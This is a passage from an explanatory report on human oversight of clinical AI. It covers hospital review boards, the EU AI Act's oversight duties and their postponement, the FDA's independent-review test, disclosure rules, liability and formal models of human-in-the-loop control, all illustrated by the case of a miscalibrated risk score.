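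Time is also the main practical objection to these boards. In 2024, Stanford's team had enough staff to complete one assessment stage a month, with two in progress at any time, so each stage took about two months. At that pace, the team would need more than two years to take nine AI tools through all three stages. If a third of proposals advanced, as two of the first six did, it could start about seven a year and finish two or three, slightly below its goal of three to five. Meanwhile, patients would go without any tools that could have helped them.

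Boards can shorten the queue by reviewing less risky tools less thoroughly. Stanford assessed only the ethics of a plan to have GPT-4 draft replies to patients' messages, so that a pilot could begin. For its first project, Pennsylvania's committee chose a low-risk program that looks for fatty liver on scans taken for other reasons. Radiologists could check the program's outlines of the liver and spleen before including its measurements in a report.

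Even with that tool, both kinds of expert had to choose a cut-off. On 991 scans, one common cut-off for fatty liver would have identified about 22 cases and another about 63.

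## What the law requires the overseer to understand

Hospitals largely decide for themselves who sits on a review board. Lawmakers have paid more attention to the people who use an AI system. American rules depend on the doctor to review the reasons for a recommendation, while European rules let the hospital choose its overseers but list what they must be able to do.

### The European duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices that use AI. It separates the provider, usually the company that developed the system, from the deployer, such as a hospital that uses it. Article 14 applies to providers. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider has to supply the system in a form that enables overseers to:

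- understand its capacities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely.

A model expert would be best at the first task, and a doctor at deciding when to override. Interpreting the output takes both kinds of expertise. A doctor can understand what 15% means and still misinterpret the score if the model's scores are too high at her hospital. Article 14 doesn't mention calibration and requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so it is unclear whether a provider has to give the hospital any way to discover the error.

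The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out separate duties for deployers. A deployer such as a hospital must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them, but the article doesn't specify what the overseers must be competent in. Either a cardiologist with no training in statistics or a data scientist who has never treated a patient might qualify.

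The same article requires the hospital to monitor the system. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the logs include the scores, a data scientist could compare the scores with what happened to the patients. Six months is long enough to check predictions of readmission within 30 days, but too short to check predictions of heart disease within ten years. The article doesn't expressly require anyone to make the comparison.

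Authority can also be hard to provide in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes overseers who are formally allowed to override a system but don't, because they feel unqualified to challenge it or fear the consequences if it turns out to be right. One of its examples is the algorithm that the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used to adjust students' grades in 2020, which gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, but Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm. The statisticians had model expertise and the teachers knew the students, but neither group could correct the results.

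The EDPS calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. By that standard, a hospital would have to count the mistakes its overseers corrected and the mistakes they introduced, as Vedadi and colleagues did for the physicians who edited g-AMIE's diagnoses, rather than just list the overseers' qualifications. The EDPS also recommends that systems display confidence scores, but these would mislead the doctor if they were as badly calibrated as the risk scores.

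### Whether several people can share the duties

Both articles refer to "natural persons" in the plural, and Article 26 lets the deployer organise its own staff. The natural reading is that a hospital may have a data scientist monitor the model and doctors decide when to override it. On a stricter reading, every overseer would need all five abilities, and most hospitals would struggle to find anyone who qualified. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" support the looser reading.

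But under the looser reading, everyone can do their job and the decision can still be wrong. The data scientist could record that the scores are twice the true risk, while the doctor, who can override any score, sees no reason to. Neither article expressly requires the data scientist to tell the doctor. The duty to suspend a risky system might help, since it falls on the hospital as a whole, and a regulator could argue that whatever the data scientist knows counts as known to the hospital. A hospital could avoid the problem with a written rule that doctors who use the score receive the test results and an instruction such as "halve these numbers".

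The Act does require two people in one situation. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The EU or a member state can waive this by law for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate.

This rule has two people make the same judgement and doesn't combine two kinds of knowledge. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1% of false matches, but at least one will reject about 10% of true ones. If the same resemblances fool them both, they may confirm as many as 10% of false matches, the same share as one checker working alone.

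Even independent checkers need to know how often the system is right. If 500 of 1,000 proposed matches are true, the two checkers will confirm about 451 true matches and five false ones. If only ten are true, they will confirm about nine true matches and ten false ones, so more than half of the matches they confirm will be wrong. The checkers can't tell how often the system is right by comparing two photographs, but a model expert who had tested the system could tell them. A third checker would reduce the errors but wouldn't have that information either.

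### What applies now

Most of these duties don't bind anyone yet. They were due to apply to the first high-risk systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. One of those standards, on human oversight, was still under development in December 2025, according to the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. The table gives the new dates, from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, along with two rules already in force.

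| Rule | Where it applies | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Support for staff's AI literacy (AI Act, Article 4) | All providers and deployers | In force |
| Limits on fully automated decisions (data protection law, Article 22) | Decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | In force |
| Human oversight (AI Act, Articles 14 and 26) | Listed uses, such as credit scoring and emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
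| Human oversight (AI Act, Articles 14 and 26) | Products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The literacy rule originally required organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but the Omnibus weakened this to taking measures that support AI literacy. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, organisations do not have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. Lawmakers made the change mainly because of the burden on small companies. A hospital could probably comply by offering a course, although in the trials in Lahore, errors in ChatGPT's recommendations still misled physicians who had taken one.

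The rule on automated decisions covers more than its wording suggests. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though someone at the bank formally decides. By similar reasoning, a hospital whose doctors followed every score might find it hard to argue that a human had made the decisions.

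The Omnibus may also weaken Article 14 for medical devices. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, the Commission has until August 2027 to specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection, so that parts of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 need not apply. Article 26, which requires deployers to appoint competent overseers, is not on that list, so a hospital could still have to appoint them for a device whose maker no longer had to meet all of Article 14. This would do no harm if medical device law gave those overseers the same help.

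### The American test of independent review

In the United States, the legal requirements depend largely on whether a program counts as a medical device, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices. In 2016, Congress decided that software for health professionals is not a device if it meets four conditions. The first three, in short, are that the software must not analyse images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, and must support a professional's decision without dictating it. Fourth, the developer must intend the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

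The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), is not legally binding. The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by stating the software's purpose, its intended patients and the information it uses. They should also explain in plain language how they built and tested it, describe the data well enough for a doctor to judge whether her own patients are similar, and tell her about missing or unexpected information in the current case.

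Software for urgent decisions fails the condition, because a doctor is unlikely to have time for a review. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation for the agency, gives the example of a program that looks for sepsis or a stroke in patients' records and raises an alarm. Such a program remains a device, and Epic's sepsis model seems to fit that description.

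The doctor with the inflated scores might be using a program like another of the FDA's examples, which predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Under the previous guidance, from 2022, a risk score for a specific disease counted as a device function. The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce its device rules for such a program if it gives the only clinically appropriate recommendation and meets the other conditions. A program that predicted an event within 24 hours would still come under FDA oversight.

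The doctor checks that the patient's blood pressure is correct and that each risk factor makes medical sense. She reads that the developers tested the model on thousands of patients, who seem similar to hers, and that it ranked them well by risk. She has now done the review that the FDA describes. She treats the patient because the model's risk estimate of 15% is above her threshold of 10%, but the true risk is 7.5%. More time wouldn't have helped her, because the evidence of the error is in the hospital's outcome records.

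The test works better for software that applies published guidelines. In one of the FDA's examples, a program lists treatment options for a patient with kidney failure and shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria. A doctor can read the guideline and see whether the program has applied it correctly. With a statistical score, she can check the inputs but can't work out whether they should produce a score of 15% or 7.5%.

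A program that doctors can't review may therefore get more outside scrutiny than one they supposedly can. FDA staff may examine the evidence for a program that remains a device, while the doctor may be the only outside check on an exempt one. Even after FDA review, a model that was well calibrated in the developer's studies can still be wrong in the doctor's hospital. The European rules suit this case better, at least on paper, because from August 2028 a hospital could assign its data scientist to monitor a high-risk medical device.

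### What developers have to disclose

A separate American regulation, HTI-1, covers the information that comes with a model. The federal health department issued it in 2024 for companies that sell certified patient-record software. From January 2025, these companies had to give users access to 31 items of information about each predictive model they supplied, including the data behind the model, uses to avoid, test results on outside data, and how the developer would monitor the model.

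The rule came closer to what the doctor needs, since one item it listed was the model's validity on local data. But the software could display that no local results were available. The rule also didn't specifically require calibration, so a company could instead report how well its model ranked patients, as developers usually do. Nor did the rule cover every model, because a hospital can buy one from another company or build its own.

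In December 2025, the department proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider effort to cut regulation. A hospital that doesn't want to depend on the rule could put the same list into its contract with the vendor and add a calibration test on its own patients. Large hospitals are more likely to have someone who can negotiate such a clause and understand the results.

The FDA warns against overloading doctors with information and advises developers to put the most decision-relevant information first. Developers can't easily tell what that is, because whether an inflated score matters depends on the action threshold. A one-page summary for doctors and a technical report for the hospital's data scientist would probably work better than one document for both.

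### Who may be liable

A patient harmed by a treatment given because of an inflated score might sue the doctor, the hospital or the developer. The law differs between countries, and courts have decided few cases about medical AI. In general, a doctor is negligent if her care falls below that of a reasonable doctor, and it may well be reasonable to believe a score that her hospital told her to use. A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence. It may also be liable for its own fault if it never tested the score, or if its data scientist knew the scores were inflated and nobody told the doctors.

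The developer may be liable for a defective product, though American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. A new EU directive expressly does so, and it covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, courts may in some cases presume a defect if technical complexity would make it excessively difficult for the victim to prove one.

Each of these parties can try to protect itself with a warning. The developer may tell hospitals to test the model locally, which is useful if the hospital has a data scientist. The hospital may put a line on the screen reminding doctors to use their own judgement, but this leaves the doctor responsible for an error she cannot detect.

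Madeleine Clare Elish, who co-wrote the study of the Sepsis Watch nurses, calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. A person in a moral crumple zone takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but repeatedly misclassified her, partly because nobody had programmed it to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. It warned the safety driver 0.2 seconds before impact, about the time a person takes to react. The driver was looking down, allegedly at a phone, and later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

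Uber faced no criminal charges but settled with the victim's family, so Chiodo and colleagues go slightly too far when they write that the law failed to hold it accountable in any way. The driver had more control than the doctor does, since someone watching the road might have seen the pedestrian in time.

### Human involvement and responsibility

Chiodo and colleagues also offer a formal analysis of what it means to have a "human in the loop". They borrow a device from the theory of computation, a machine that can pause to consult an "oracle" and then continue with the answer. Here the oracle is a person. A question to this person is "real" if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. The power to stop the machine doesn't count. This gives three main arrangements:

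- In trivial monitoring, the machine asks no real questions, and the person can only let it continue or stop it.
- In endpoint action, it asks one real question at the end, and the answer is the final result.
- In involved interaction, it asks more than one real question, possibly with no fixed limit.

In their example, a route planner could offer the driver one route to accept or refuse, offer several to choose from, or consult the driver throughout about departure times, stops and types of road. A doctor who sees a risk score and then chooses a treatment is an example of endpoint action.

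Chiodo and colleagues argue that European law concentrates on the person's role at the end of the process, and that meaningful oversight requires more involvement. Each real question reveals something about what the machine is doing, which breaks one large black box into several smaller ones. But the more information the person and the machine exchange, the harder it is to tell whose contribution caused a bad result. They call this an unavoidable trade-off between explainability and responsibility. When the person acts only at the end, it is easier to identify who approved the result, but that person may have understood little of how the machine reached it.

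Asking the doctor more questions would not necessarily help her. She could correctly answer everything a program asked about the patient's symptoms, history and wishes without discovering that the program's scores are twice the true risk. The program or the hospital would have to get that information from the data scientist.

If it did, the trade-off might be less strict. Suppose the data scientist signs a record that the scores are calibrated, and the doctor signs one stating her threshold. If a patient later comes to harm, an investigator can see which of them was wrong, and the process is easier to explain than a bare score. But the records would help less in the earlier case, where both correct for the inflation without telling each other. Only the combination of the two corrections is harmful, so even a complete record wouldn't settle who was to blame. The hospital seems most to blame,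 because it let them work separately.

For cases where nobody can separate the contributions, Chiodo and colleagues look to British law on mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Some victims had inhaled asbestos while working for several employers, and nobody could tell which exposure had caused the disease. In 2006, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that the same principles could guide courts when people and AI systems jointly cause harm, so that the person doesn't bear all the liability.

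To apply proportional liability, though, a court needs a way to measure each party's share. It can estimate how long someone worked with asbestos, but it has no similar measure for dividing the harm between a developer's inflated score and a hospital's failure to test it. Parliament reversed the 2006 ruling for mesothelioma within months, allowing victims to claim full compensation from any one of the responsible employers. A similar rule for medical AI would let an injured patient claim full compensation from the hospital, which could then try to recover a share from the developer.
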